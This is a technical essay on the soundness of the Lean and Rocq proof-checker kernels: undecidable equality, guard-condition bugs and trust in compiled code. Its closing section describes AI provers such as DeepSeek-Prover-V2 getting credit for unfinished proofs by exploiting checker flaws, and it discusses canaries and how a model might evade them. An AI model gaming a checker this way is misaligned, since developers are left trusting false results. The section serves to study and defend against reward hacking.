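A procedure that always answered this question correctly would solve the halting problem, so none exists. (Carneiro's slides reverse the condition, so that the equality holds when M runs forever, but this looks like a slip and doesn't change the conclusion.) Type checking is also undecidable, because `Eq.refl 0` proves `f 0 h₀ = 0` only if the two sides are definitionally equal.

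The argument doesn't use Lean's axioms, and Felicissimo and colleagues note that it holds with or without impredicativity. They also credit the result to 2019 work by Gilbert, Cockx, Sozeau and Tabareau. The argument applies to any theory that has definitional proof irrelevance and lets accessibility proofs drive definitional computation.

### The part of the relation that Lean checks

The kernel's test can therefore cover only part of the relation that the written rules define. In particular, the kernel doesn't unfold a recursor like the one for `Loop` or `Acc` when its proof is only a variable. It waits for a constructor. This avoids many endless computations, but costs the test a property that one expects of any equality. Consider three terms from the `Loop` example:

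```
fix x          fix (mk x)          f (fix x)
```

The kernel's equality test isn't transitive, although the written relation is transitive by definition. The kernel accepts that `fix x` equals `fix (mk x)`, because the two differ only in a proof, and that `fix (mk x)` equals `f (fix x)`, by the recursor's computation rule. But it rejects the direct claim that `fix x` equals `f (fix x)`, because the recursor is stuck on the variable `x`.

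Carneiro suggests supplying the missing middle term by wrapping part of the proof in an identity function with the right type. But evaluating the proof removes the identity function, and the middle term with it, so a term that the kernel accepts can compute to one that it rejects at the same type. Type theorists call this other defect a failure of subject reduction. Some people blamed it on Lean's quotient types, which merge elements related by a given relation. According to Jason Rute's summary in a 2022 online discussion with Carneiro, Carneiro thought the real source was subsingleton elimination together with proof irrelevance.

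### A computation that never ends

The endless computations so far needed a false hypothesis, but Lean's standard axioms are enough to produce an endless computation without any hypothesis. Abel and Coquand (2020) gave the construction in *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality*, and used it to refute Benjamin Werner's 2008 conjecture that computation always terminates in a theory of this kind.

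The construction starts from a proposition that is obviously true, "every proposition implies itself":

```
Taut  :=  (A : Prop) → A → A
```

This definition is impredicative because A ranges over all propositions, including ones built from `Taut`, such as `Taut → Taut`. The identity function `id` proves that proposition.

The next ingredient is propositional extensionality, the standard axiom that equivalent propositions are equal. Any two true propositions are equivalent, so given a proof a of A, the axiom provides a proof e(A, a) that `Taut → Taut` equals A. Now define:

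```
delta  :=  fun z => z (Taut → Taut) id z
omega  :=  fun A a => cast e(A, a) delta
Omega  :=  delta omega
```

`delta` is a proof of `Taut → Taut`. It takes a proof z of `Taut`, applies it to the proposition `Taut → Taut`, and gets back a function, which it applies to z itself. `omega` is a proof of `Taut`. Given a proposition A with a proof a, it has to return a proof of A. It could have returned a, but it converts `delta` into a proof of A instead. `Omega` then computes like this:

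```
delta omega
  ≡  omega (Taut → Taut) id omega
  ≡  cast e(Taut → Taut, id) delta omega
  ≡  delta omega
```

The computation has returned to where it started. The last step depends on proof irrelevance. At that point the cast goes from `Taut → Taut` to itself, but its proof comes from an axiom and never computes to `refl`. In a theory that required `refl`, the computation would stop there. Lean compares the two types, finds them the same, and drops the cast.

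Jean-Yves Girard had found a similar loop in 1971, using an operator that converted between any two types and returned its input unchanged when they were the same. Abel and Coquand's `cast` also requires a proof that the types are equal, but this doesn't prevent the loop if nothing inspects the proof. They also give a version that replaces propositional extensionality with the absurd hypothesis that all propositions are equal. Both versions use impredicativity, and Abel and Coquand leave open whether equality could cause such a loop without it.

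`Omega` is a proof, and the kernel rarely has a reason to evaluate proofs, since it can treat any two proofs of a proposition as equal without looking at them. Abel and Coquand therefore asked whether type checking might escape the problem. In Lean it doesn't, as Carneiro showed with a short example for Lean 4:

```lean
inductive Foo : Prop where
  | mk : Taut → Foo
```

`Foo` stores only a proof, so it qualifies for subsingleton elimination, and a function can return the number 1 for every proof of `Foo`. When this function is applied to a proof built with `Omega` and Lean checks whether the result equals 1, the kernel evaluates the proof, looking for `mk`, and loops. The result does equal 1 under the written rules, since the proof is equal to one that starts with `mk`, but the algorithm never confirms it.

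### What this means for soundness

None of this gives a proof of `False`, but it rules out a common way of showing that Lean has no such proof. In a theory where every computation ends, a proof of `False` with no hypotheses would compute to a constructor of `False`, which has no constructors. Carneiro's consistency proof instead interprets terms as sets. It requires definitionally equal terms to stand for the same set, but doesn't require computations to end. Abel and Coquand likewise say that their result doesn't put consistency in doubt.

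For the kernel, Lennon-Bertrand (2025), in *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?*, separates three properties that people tend to run together when they call an equality test correct:

| Property | Meaning | Lean's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Positive soundness | Whenever the test answers yes, the terms are equal | Intended, but not yet fully proved |
| Negative soundness | Whenever the test answers no, the terms are not equal | Fails, as with `fix x` |
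| Termination | The test always answers | Fails, as with `Foo` |

Trust in accepted theorems depends mainly on positive soundness, but wrongly judging two terms unequal can occasionally let a false proof through too. This happened when the kernel failed to recognise `Sort (imax 1 0)` as `Prop`. An AI prover that submitted `Omega` would waste the checker's time but wouldn't get credit for a false theorem.

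Kernels limit the waste by stopping some checks before they finish. Carneiro notes that Lean's official kernel has timeouts and depth limits, though not in every part. His own checker, Lean4Lean, has enough "fuel" for 1,000 nested calls to its main functions and reports an error if it runs out. This is enough to check all of Mathlib. Felicissimo and colleagues warn that limits and search strategies make acceptance fragile, because a subtle change in how Lean unfolds definitions can break a proof that it used to accept. Lean now blocks computation with proofs of well-foundedness unless users ask for it.

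The kernel should therefore accept the equation between `fix x` and `f (fix x)` according to the written relation, but reject it according to the algorithm. A checker that unfolded recursors on variables a few times before giving up would accept the equation and disagree with Lean's kernel, although neither had made an unsound step. A disagreement between two checkers is worth investigating, but it doesn't by itself show that either has a soundness bug.

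It is easier to show that a checker has wrongly rejected an equality than that it has wrongly accepted one. A critic can prove a wrong rejection by writing out the missing steps, which a long enough search would eventually find. After a wrong acceptance, that search would never end because no such steps exist, so the critic needs other evidence, such as a proof of `False` that uses the equality or a model in which the two terms stand for different things.

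Carneiro judges Lean4Lean against the relation. He aims to prove that everything it accepts follows from the rules, and says in his 2025 slides that he won't try to prove that it accepts everything it should. He also copied the official kernel's search strategy closely enough that the two should unfold definitions the same number of times, so testers can give both programs the same random inputs and treat even small differences as suspicious.

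### Rocq's stricter universe

Rocq's developers wanted definitional proof irrelevance without making equality undecidable. Gilbert, Cockx, Sozeau and Tabareau supplied the theory in 2019, and Rocq has since had a separate universe of strict propositions, called `SProp`. Any two proofs of a strict proposition are definitionally equal, as in Lean. Unlike Lean, `SProp` allows only one of the three main cases of subsingleton elimination, `False`. A proof of equality or accessibility in `SProp` can be used to prove another strict proposition, but not to construct data.

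This removes the loops described above, because no computation on data depends on a proof that might be a variable, an axiom or `Omega`. Gilbert also formally proved that, in a version of the theory without impredicativity, computation ends and type checking is decidable. Agda adopted the same restriction.

| Universe | Are all proofs of a proposition definitionally equal? | Which proofs can produce data? | Main cost |
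|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's `Prop` | Yes | `False`, equality, accessibility | Undecidable equality |
| Rocq's `Prop` | No | `False`, equality, accessibility | Explicit conversions between terms that differ only in proofs |
| Rocq's `SProp` | Yes | `False` | No data from proofs of equality or accessibility |

`SProp` considerably limits what a proof can be used for. A user who has proved in `SProp` that 0 + n = n can't use the proof to turn a list of length 0 + n into a list of length n. An accessibility proof in `SProp` also can't justify a recursive function that returns a number. Felicissimo and colleagues report that Rocq users fall back on the older `Prop` for both purposes, and that Agda users keep everything in Agda's universes of ordinary data.

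### Recent attempts to get both

Loïc Pujet and Nicolas Tabareau, later with Yann Leray, developed a good alternative for equality, a version of Rocq's theory with observational equality. Its `cast` computes from the types and does not use the proof. A cast from `Nat` to `Nat` reduces to its argument. A cast from one function type to another returns a new function, which converts its argument back to the old type, applies the old function, and converts the result to the new type. Equality proofs in `SProp` can then be used to move data between types, and type checking stays decidable even though `SProp` is impredicative. Felicissimo and colleagues expect the theory in a future release of Rocq.

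Accessibility was the remaining case. The undecidability argument rules out a perfect solution, so Felicissimo and colleagues use two theories. In the everyday theory, a function defined by accessibility satisfies its recursive equation only propositionally. The user can rewrite with the equation, but the kernel doesn't apply it during computation, so type checking remains decidable. In the companion theory, the equation is definitional, and type checking may loop.

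The companion theory is provably conservative over the everyday one, which means that if a statement can be expressed in the everyday theory and proved in the companion theory, it can also be proved in the everyday theory. A translation from companion proofs to everyday ones replaces each definitional unfolding with a propositional equality and inserts casts where types no longer match. A user can therefore switch to the companion theory for a single proof and then switch back. Since nothing will ever inspect the proof, Rocq can record the theorem without carrying out the translation.

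Speed is the main reason to switch. In one experiment, Felicissimo and colleagues wrote an evaluator for System F, a small typed programming language, and justified its recursion by a proof that all System F programs terminate. They then had Rocq confirm that 2ⁿ⁺¹ = 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ by running the evaluator, using each approach in turn:

| n | Evaluating the termination proof in `Prop` | Rewriting in the everyday theory | Computing in the companion theory |
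|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 s | 12.2 s | 0.002 s |
| 3 | Over 30 min | 35.4 s | 0.005 s |
| 4 | Over 30 min | 147 s | 0.015 s |
| 9 | Over 30 min | Over 30 min | 14.3 s |

The older `Prop` is slow because Rocq must evaluate the termination proof before each step. When that proof is simple, as for the greatest common divisor, `Prop` is as fast as the companion theory. Rewriting remains slow even then, because each step makes the proof term larger.

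Full evaluation in the companion theory can fail to stop, as it did when Felicissimo and colleagues evaluated the greatest common divisor of 2ⁿ and 2 with n left as a variable. Only terms without variables are certain to reach a numeral, so for a statement about all n, they recommend the everyday theory and rewriting.

Felicissimo and colleagues checked most of these results in Rocq and did the final step of the consistency proof on paper. The theorems don't apply directly to Lean because its axiom of choice produces data from proofs, so it isn't among the axioms they allow. But conservativity is a reason to expect that the undecidable part of Lean's equality mostly shortens proofs and doesn't let Lean prove much that it otherwise couldn't.

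Other researchers accept that some computations never end and study what can still be proved. Lennon-Bertrand showed that, for a smaller type theory, injectivity of type constructors is enough for positive soundness, even without termination. Injectivity means, for example, that if the function types A → B and A′ → B′ are definitionally equal, then so are A and A′, and B and B′. It is closely tied to unique typing, whose published proof for Lean turned out to have an error.

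Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation*, have since proved injectivity for several theories in which computation can run forever. Earlier methods typically computed each type to a final form and reasoned about that form, which fails if there isn't one. The new method describes a type through finite pieces of information, such as "this is a function type", which are available even if the type's computation never finishes. The paper also extends the method to a universe of strict propositions with definitional proof irrelevance, but doesn't yet cover proof irrelevance combined with an equality whose proofs can move data, the combination Lean uses.

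## Recursion checks, projections and built-in numbers

Lean's endless computations don't give a proof of `False`, but an endless recursive definition can. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, give a one-line example:

```rocq
Fixpoint boom (x : nat) : False := boom x.
```

`Fixpoint` is Rocq's command for defining a recursive function. The function `boom` takes a number and returns a proof of `False`, so `boom 0` would prove `False`. Its body has the right type, because `boom x` would be a proof of `False` if `boom` existed. Ordinary type checking can't rule the definition out, so Rocq's kernel needs a separate test that recursive functions terminate.

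### Rocq's guard condition

That test is called the guard condition. A recursive function has one argument on which it recurses, and each recursive call must use a smaller piece of that argument, which the function gets by pattern matching. Compare two functions on Rocq's natural numbers, where `O` is zero and `S` is the successor:

```rocq
Fixpoint copy (n : nat) : nat :=
  match n with
  | O => O
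  | S m => S (copy m)
  end.

Fixpoint inf (n : nat) : nat :=
  match n with
  | O => O
  | S m => S (inf n)
  end.
```

Rocq should accept `copy`, because m is one less than n and the calls eventually reach zero. It must reject `inf`, which calls itself on the same number. Unfolding `inf 1` once gives `S (inf 1)`, so `inf 1` would equal its own successor.

Read strictly, this rule also excludes many functions that do terminate, because the smaller piece may pass through another `match`, or into a second recursive function, before a recursive call uses it. Rocq's developers have therefore kept adjusting the rule. Tan and Forster trace the first guard checker to Christine Paulin-Mohring in 1994. Pierre Boutillier relaxed it in 2012 to follow values into a `match`, and Maxime Dénès tightened it in 2014. Hugo Herbelin tightened it again in 2022, then relaxed it in 2024 for nested recursive functions.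 The 2022 restriction dealt with recursive calls in parts of a term that evaluation may discard. A function with such a call could finish under one order of evaluation and run forever under another.

The checker is now about 1,000 lines of OCaml. Tan and Forster write that, because so many people have changed it, "there is no exact, abstract specification of it". They have rewritten it in Rocq as a first step towards extracting a written rule.

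### What the guard checker has missed

The 2014 restriction followed the discovery that the guard condition contradicted propositional extensionality, an axiom assumed in the sets part of Rocq's own library. According to Coq's bug list, the contradiction had existed unnoticed since version 6.1. It arose because the checker still counted a term as smaller after a cast along an equality had changed its type. The problem is listed as an incompatibility rather than a bug, which is fair, since the code did what its developers intended.

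VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes a related problem, found later, with the data Rocq keeps about which parts of a type are recursive. A cast can change this data for a type's parameter without changing the type itself, and the guard checker didn't recheck the data afterwards.

The 2024 relaxation probably introduced another flaw, in how the checker identified uniform arguments, which a nested function passes unchanged in every recursive call. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, the checker examined only calls that a function made to itself. If two nested functions called only each other, it treated all their arguments as uniform, even one that grew with each call.

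VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes a function that passes itself as an argument to a second recursive function. Rocq's guard checker didn't follow the calls that the second function made. Vasilev (2026) reported what looks like the same flaw to the Linux distribution Fedora in August, in *CVE-2026-72705 rocq*. Fedora closed the report in October by shipping Rocq 9.3.0.

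Coq's list, which runs to version 8.20, has five entries that involve the guard condition. The Rocq Prover release notes add three inconsistencies fixed in version 9.1, in September 2025, and VulnCheck's three bring the total to at least eleven. Honest users can run into such flaws too. The release notes for MetaRocq 9.0.1 mention a repair to one of the project's own proofs, which had relied on a flaw in the guard checker.

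### Recursors in place of a guard

Lean's kernel has no guard condition because it has no recursive functions apart from recursors. It receives `copy` roughly as

```lean
fun n => Nat.rec (motive := fun _ => Nat)
  Nat.zero (fun m r => Nat.succ r) n
```

The step gets the smaller number m and the result r for m, but not the function itself. It therefore can't use the result for n, so `inf` has no translation. Lean's elaborator must translate each recursive function a user writes. If it translates one incorrectly, the user may get an error or the wrong function, but not a contradiction.

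Carneiro notes that this moves the complexity into the code that generates recursors. He thinks it is too early to say which approach is simpler, since many of the important theorems are unfinished. The nested-type bugs of July 2026 were in the code that handles inductive declarations, so Lean has the problem too. But Lean's kernel runs this code only on declarations of new types, whereas Rocq has to check every recursive function. The guard flaws also involve functions that a user can write in ordinary source code, while the Collatz exploit needed a metaprogram.

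### Rocq's modules

A Rocq module is a collection of definitions, and a module type is an interface listing what a module must provide. A functor builds a new module from any module that fits a given interface. Rocq's kernel implements all three features and has to check that each module fits the required interface.

Coq's list has five entries under "Module system". From version 8.11 to 8.18, the kernel let a module supply anything where the interface specified a built-in operation. The list rates the risk as high for any interface that contains such an operation. The separate checker, coqchk, had the same flaw. In versions 8.2 to 8.4, Coq's compiled files omitted some universe constraints from modules. Enrico Tassi found that flaw by running coqchk on the Mathematical Components library. According to the list, someone could have exploited it by mistake.

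Functors can also hide assumptions. Two such bugs remain open in the 8.20 list. In both, Rocq's command for printing a theorem's assumptions omits unsafe settings that a functor used. Coqchk rejects the resulting files.

Lean's kernel has no functors. Lean does have a module system, which controls what one file reveals to another. Version 4.33.0 fixed a soundness issue in that system that didn't affect users of comparator.

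### What a projection leaves out

A structure is an inductive type with a single constructor, such as the type of pairs. Lean's theory needs no special operation to extract the first half of a pair p, because a recursor can do it:

```lean
Prod.rec (motive := fun _ => A) (fun a b => a) p
```

Lean 4's kernel also has a short form, `proj Prod 0 p`, which contains only the structure's name, the field's number and the value. The kernel extracts fields constantly, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the short form is more efficient.

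The short form leaves out the type A, so a program that translates it back into a recursor must first infer the type of p. Carneiro calls the short form the hardest construct to translate. The translation also isn't unique. If the first half of p is a list of type `LengthList Int (2 + 2)`, the program might equally well infer the type `LengthList Int 4`, which gives a translation that is definitionally equal but not identical.

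A field's type can also depend on an earlier field. In the `Below5` example, the second field of b is a proof that `b.val < 5`. To find this type, a checker goes through the constructor's type from left to right and replaces each earlier field with its projection from b.

Before allowing a projection, a checker must verify that the value belongs to a type with one constructor and no indices, that the field exists, and that the name in the projection matches the value's type. nanoda failed to check the name in the Collatz case. If the value is a proof, the checker must also verify that the field is a proof. The pseudocode in *Type Checking in Lean 4* omits this last test, so a checker that followed it exactly would be unsound.

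The official kernel has the test but has wrongly skipped it at least twice. The first time, it didn't recognise `Sort (imax 1 0)` as `Prop`. The Lean Language Reference records the second under fix #14807. To check whether a value is a proof, the kernel computes the type of the value's type and looks for `Prop`. If the computation got stuck before reaching a universe, the kernel treated the value as a non-proof and allowed the projection. Nanoda had the same bug. The official kernel now rejects such a term.

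Version 8.5 of Rocq introduced primitive projections, and Rocq's bug list records two resulting bugs involving the guard condition. The guard checker ignored some arguments of projections, and developers allowed recursive structures without updating the guard condition to cover them.

### How the kernel uses eta

Eta is the rule that a structure equals the one rebuilt from its fields. It lets Lean's kernel compare an unknown pair p with (a, b) by comparing p.1 with a and p.2 with b. To apply a recursor to p, the kernel first replaces p with (p.1, p.2), so a function that matches on a pair can compute even when the pair is a variable. Any two elements of a structure with no fields are equal, because there are no fields to compare.

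Written accounts disagree about which types the eta rule covers. Carneiro limits it to non-recursive types, whereas *Type Checking in Lean 4* requires only a single constructor and no indices. If a recursive type's constructor `mk` took another element of that type, eta would turn s into `mk s.1`, then into `mk (mk s.1.1)`, and so on forever. The book's pseudocode for eta also has a numbering mistake. It skips a structure's parameters twice, so on a pair it would look for a field that doesn't exist.

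Rocq is more restrictive. Since version 9.2, it allows primitive projections for records whose fields are all strict propositions, but it doesn't apply eta to those records. With eta, any two elements of such a record would be equal, because their corresponding fields are always equal.

### Numbers and strings

To make arithmetic fast, Lean's kernel stores one million as a binary number rather than as a million applications of `succ`. When both arguments of an addition compute to numerals, the kernel passes them to its arithmetic library. When a recursor needs a constructor, the kernel turns a numeral such as 5 into `succ 4`.

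Carneiro's formal theory expands every numeral into successors, so the numeral becomes exponentially longer but its meaning is unambiguous. A checker still has to check that the file it receives defines addition in the standard way. For equality and quotient types, it can compare the file's definitions with versions built into its own code. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the elaborated definitions of arithmetic are too complex for this comparison, and the Lean community hasn't settled on another method.

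Users therefore have to trust the arithmetic library as well as the kernel. Running several checkers with different libraries reduces the risk, since a false result would have to get past all of them. Strings raise a similar issue, because Carneiro's theory treats a string as a list of characters but Lean stores it as a sequence of bytes. The kernel converts "ok" into a list of the characters numbered 111 and 107 only when it needs to.

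The kernel also relies on Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when none are left. The Lean Language Reference reports that this 32-bit count could overflow, and that on a machine with enough memory the resulting corruption could lead the official kernel to accept a proof of `False`. Fix #14838 freezes the count instead of letting it overflow.

Rocq's built-in types include machine integers, floating-point numbers and arrays. In versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, long multiplication was wrong on 32-bit machines. The risk is marked critical in Coq's list because the error affected every calculation with the library's large numbers. Rocq describes floating-point operations with axioms, and in version 8.11 the axiom for "less than or equal" was wrong and allowed a proof of `False`.

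Lean recently took a different approach to floating-point numbers. Before version 4.33.0, its logic contained no information about them. The Lean Language Reference describes a new model, written in Lean, that defines each operation. Developers compared the model with the machine's arithmetic on a standard set of test cases. The kernel can now compute with the model to prove that 0.1 + 0.2 differs from 0.3. A mistake in the model would make theorems about floating-point numbers misleading, but unlike a false axiom, it couldn't make the logic inconsistent.

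### Trusting compiled code

Lean can prove some statements by running a test. For example, the tactic `decide` can prove that a particular number is prime by having the kernel evaluate a primality test. Kernel evaluation can be very slow, so `native_decide` runs a compiled version of the test instead.

A user then has to trust much more than the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists three further assumptions for compiled programs: any hand-written replacement for a Lean function agrees with that function's definition, Lean's compiler preserves the program's meaning, and so does the C compiler. The string-slicing fault that Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem violated the first assumption. Mathlib bans `native_decide` because a proof that uses it depends on the whole compiler. Since Mathlib's theorems build on one another, one such proof could make thousands of others depend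 on the compiler too.

Lean's list of axioms is supposed to show this dependence, but it once missed some cases. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, pointed out that the kernel could run compiled code while testing definitional equality. The result could then affect a proof without any axiom appearing in the list, and a program that gave different results on different runs could lead to a contradiction. He proposed turning the responsible function into an axiom so that it would appear in the list.

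Rocq's kernel has two fast evaluators, one that compiles terms to bytecode and one that compiles them to machine code. Coq's list has 19 bugs under "Conversion machines", more than under any other heading. That heading covers both fast evaluators and the standard one. The bytecode evaluator could confuse constructors in a type with more than 256. The machine-code evaluator could give two different Rocq names the same OCaml name, which made it possible to identify `True` with `False`. Sixteen of the 19 bugs didn't affect coqchk, mainly because it has neither fast evaluator.

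### Free variables in opaque values

Lean's kernel checks that the value of an opaque definition has the right type but never unfolds the definition afterwards. In Carneiro's theory, an ordinary definition adds a constant and an equation that sets the constant equal to its value, whereas an opaque one adds only the constant.

To check a function, the kernel temporarily replaces its argument with a free variable, which has a type but no value. In a finished declaration, every variable should be bound by a function or quantifier. A leftover free variable would act as an assumption missing from the theorem's statement.

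The kernel checked for leftover free variables in the values of definitions and theorems, but not in opaque values. Patrick Hulin found the omission with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on 22 July 2026 (issue #14484). The omission didn't affect Comparator. According to the Lean Language Reference, only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted.

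The rule against free variables was never in doubt, but it was easy to overlook. *Type Checking in Lean 4* forbids free variables in a declaration's type but doesn't mention free variables in its value. Carneiro mentions that terms submitted to the kernel can't contain them, but only while explaining how the kernel represents expressions. His formal theory doesn't need a separate rule, because he proves that a term that is well typed without assumptions has no free variables. The kernel represents variables differently, so it has to check each kind of declaration for free variables explicitly. Version 4.33.0 added more of these checks, one of which may have fixed another soundness bug. It also made the kernel test more of its other unstated assumptions.

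## How provers come to exploit a checker

In 2025 DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, got credit for some proofs it hadn't finished. When the model was stuck, it sometimes wrote `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a fact that would help with the current step. If the step remains unproved, Lean inserts `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof, and warns the user. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Lean versions before 4.20.0 could lose this warning when the placeholder was involved in a mismatch between universe levels. Lean then reported success, although no theorem had gone through the kernel's ordinary check.

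The case prompted a more general worry on Lean's public chat. Proof checkers will always have some flaws, argued GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, and a prover trained on a checker's verdicts will find them if it explores enough. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers reward a prover for every proof that the checker accepts.
2. The checker accepts some proofs that it should reject.
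3. With enough attempts, the prover submits one of those proofs.
4. Training then makes the prover more likely to submit similar ones.

If all four hold, the prover ends up exploiting the flaw even though nobody wanted it to. How well they hold depends on the prover, the checker and the kind of flaw.

### What the reward measures

According to GasStationManager, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof are trained with the checker's verdict directly as the reward. That verdict depends on the kernel and also on a harness, a program that puts the prover's text into a Lean file, runs Lean, and determines from the output whether the problem counts as solved. A flaw in any part of this process can make the reward wrong.

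For DeepSeek, the weakest part was Lean's front end. Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, told GasStationManager in a reply that DeepSeek's developers had trusted the front end too much. Rerunning the kernel wouldn't have helped them, because a kernel reports no error when the theorem is missing from the file. Rute wanted a tool that would also list the axioms each proof uses and compare the theorem with the one requested, which is roughly what comparator now does.

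Proposals differ on how strict the check has to be during training. Rute suggested a fast check for training and a rigorous one for published results, while *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends putting the strictest available verification into the reward itself. Rute's arrangement takes less computing time and should keep false results out of publications, but a prover could spend much of its training learning a trick that the final check rejects. Strict checking during training removes the incentive to learn that trick, so it seems worth the extra computing time where developers can spare it.

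### Where acceptance and truth differ

In May 2025, Rute questioned whether bugs were inevitable. A checker's code can be small and heavily inspected, and people can compare its verdicts with those of other checkers or prove it correct. He thought that with good standards, the community would rarely face such problems again, short of something as ingenious as "finding a true bug in the actual kernel". In July 2026, Kumar published the Collatz "disproof", which used a kernel bug.

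Even with a sound kernel, a prover can get credit for a true formal statement that doesn't mean what its readers think. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives the example of a file that redefines the plus sign as multiplication. Lean then accepts the theorem `1 + 0 = 0`, and its standard tools for rechecking proofs and listing axioms detect no problem, because the theorem now means 1 × 0 = 0, which is true.

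Statements can also be defective from the start. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including theorems that are true only because their conditions can never be met. A prover that derives a contradiction from these conditions can earn the reward without doing any of the intended mathematics, and Lean correctly accepts the proof.

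Acceptance and truth almost certainly differ somewhere in a harness as a whole. The bugs of 2026 show that they differed in Lean's kernel too, but not that every prover could have exploited the difference. According to de Moura, all the kernel mistakes that an OpenAI system had found by 1 August could be reached only through metaprogramming. A prover that writes complete Lean files can usually write a metaprogram, but one that picks tactics from a fixed list can't.

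Which bugs a prover can exploit also depends on the harness. The Lean Language Reference separates bugs that need a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel from bugs that survive when Lean exports the proof for rechecking elsewhere. If a harness exports every proof, a prover gains nothing from the first kind, but it can still exploit bugs of the second kind unless an independent kernel catches them.

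### How many attempts it takes

Suppose that each attempt has a one-in-ten-million chance of hitting a flaw. This number is invented, as are all the others in this illustration. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hit in ten million attempts is

```
1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000  ≈  1 − 1/e  ≈  0.63
```

or about 63 percent. The result is very sensitive to the chance per attempt:

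| Invented chance per attempt | 1 million attempts | 10 million attempts | 100 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real prover and a real kernel, and the answer probably varies greatly from flaw to flaw. DeepSeek's prover needed only a tactic that a stuck model might well write anyway. The Collatz exploit needed a metaprogram that submitted an ill-typed declaration of a particular shape, and then further steps to derive `False`. Imitating ordinary proofs would not lead a model to write any of this, and random errors would almost never produce all the pieces together.

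The calculation also assumes blind, independent guesses. A model that reasons before it answers can reason about the checker as well as the theorem, especially when it has failed to find a genuine proof. Exploits may therefore be most likely on problems the model can't solve, including false statements.

Published exploits further raise the chance of exploitation, because a model may have read about them in training, as Kumar's model may have done. Fixing a bug in the latest version of Lean doesn't protect a harness that runs an older one. In August 2026, more than a year after the 2025 discussions of the DeepSeek-era bug, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* reported accepted proofs that still depended on it.

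### What training does with a hit

Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for the model's attempts at the same problem. If a model makes 100 attempts, with a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one, and Lean accepts 90 of them, each accepted proof scores 0.1 above the average. If Lean accepts only one, that proof scores 0.99 above the average, and training pushes the model towards it much harder. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare exploit that works on a problem the model can't otherwise solve.

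Reinforcing an exploit once may still not be enough for the model to learn it. If the model hits the flaw once in ten million attempts, later training on other problems may erase the effect before the next hit. Reinforcement is far more likely to last when the model can easily find the exploit again by chance, as it could with `apply?`.

GasStationManager's main complaint was that if a prover broke the checker during training, "we would not be notified". One proposed remedy is to mix canaries into the training problems. A canary is a statement that the developers know to be false, so an accepted proof of it alerts them. Developers can also include a statement together with its negation and watch for accepted proofs of both.

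Rute pointed out that a language model may not even try to prove a canary that is blatantly false, but may still exploit the checker to prove a statement that looks plausible. GasStationManager worried that if developers discard each model that a canary catches, they might end up selecting models that exploit the checker but avoid the canaries. That would require a model to tell canaries from ordinary problems, and GasStationManager didn't know whether this was realistic.

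GasStationManager also suggested having a second model read each accepted proof as a human referee would, without running Lean. In a small trial, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both noticed that the `apply?` line in one of DeepSeek's proofs left its step unproved. But both also called another DeepSeek proof invalid, although it had passed the checkers. That proof used long chains of tactics. Two proofs from 2025 are little evidence, and current models would surely do better. The false alarm is still a reason not to use such a model's opinion as a reward, since a prover might then learn to write proofs that look convincing.

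### Cheating that arose in training and benchmarks

The most direct evidence that provers exploit checkers without being told to comes from cases where someone asked only for a proof. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-Prover-V2. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Ren and colleagues at DeepSeek reported that their smaller, seven-billion-parameter model occasionally exploited the bug on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition.

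The model probably was not trying to deceive anyone. Rute noted that nobody in the discussion had seen its reasoning, in which the faulty line might have looked like a legitimate step. The proof that GasStationManager examined supports this reading. The theorem was true and states that if the product of n nonnegative numbers is 1, their sum is at least n. The prover sensibly set out to derive it from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but wrote `apply?` where the proof of that inequality should have been.

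Thomas Zhu, another participant, spotted that the prover had also misstated the inequality. It had written the exponent 1/m with whole-number division, in which 1/2 is 0. For two numbers that are both 1/2, the misstated version falsely implies that their average is at least 1. Lean had therefore appeared to accept a false step in the proof of a true theorem. This looks more like a clumsy attempt that happened to work than a plan to cheat.

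*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* tested for the same exploit more systematically. After every accepted proof, the audit made Lean print the axioms the theorem depended on, which exposes a hidden `sorry`. When the prover wrote whole proofs, the audit removed 4 solutions at a budget of 32 attempts and 8 at a budget of 128. More search produced more false successes, which is consistent with the argument, but the numbers are too small to show how fast false successes grow with search. The same audit found no such proofs from two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, so training on a checker's verdicts doesn't always lead to this exploit.

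Kimina-Prover did rely on the compiler as well as the kernel. GasStationManager found that 11 of its published solutions to miniF2F, another competition benchmark, used `native_decide`, which accepts the result of compiled code. In the solution GasStationManager examined, the tactic only counted the elements of a small set. That is an ordinary use, but rewarding a prover for using the tactic can make the prover use it more often, which exposes more of its proofs to any fault in the compiler.

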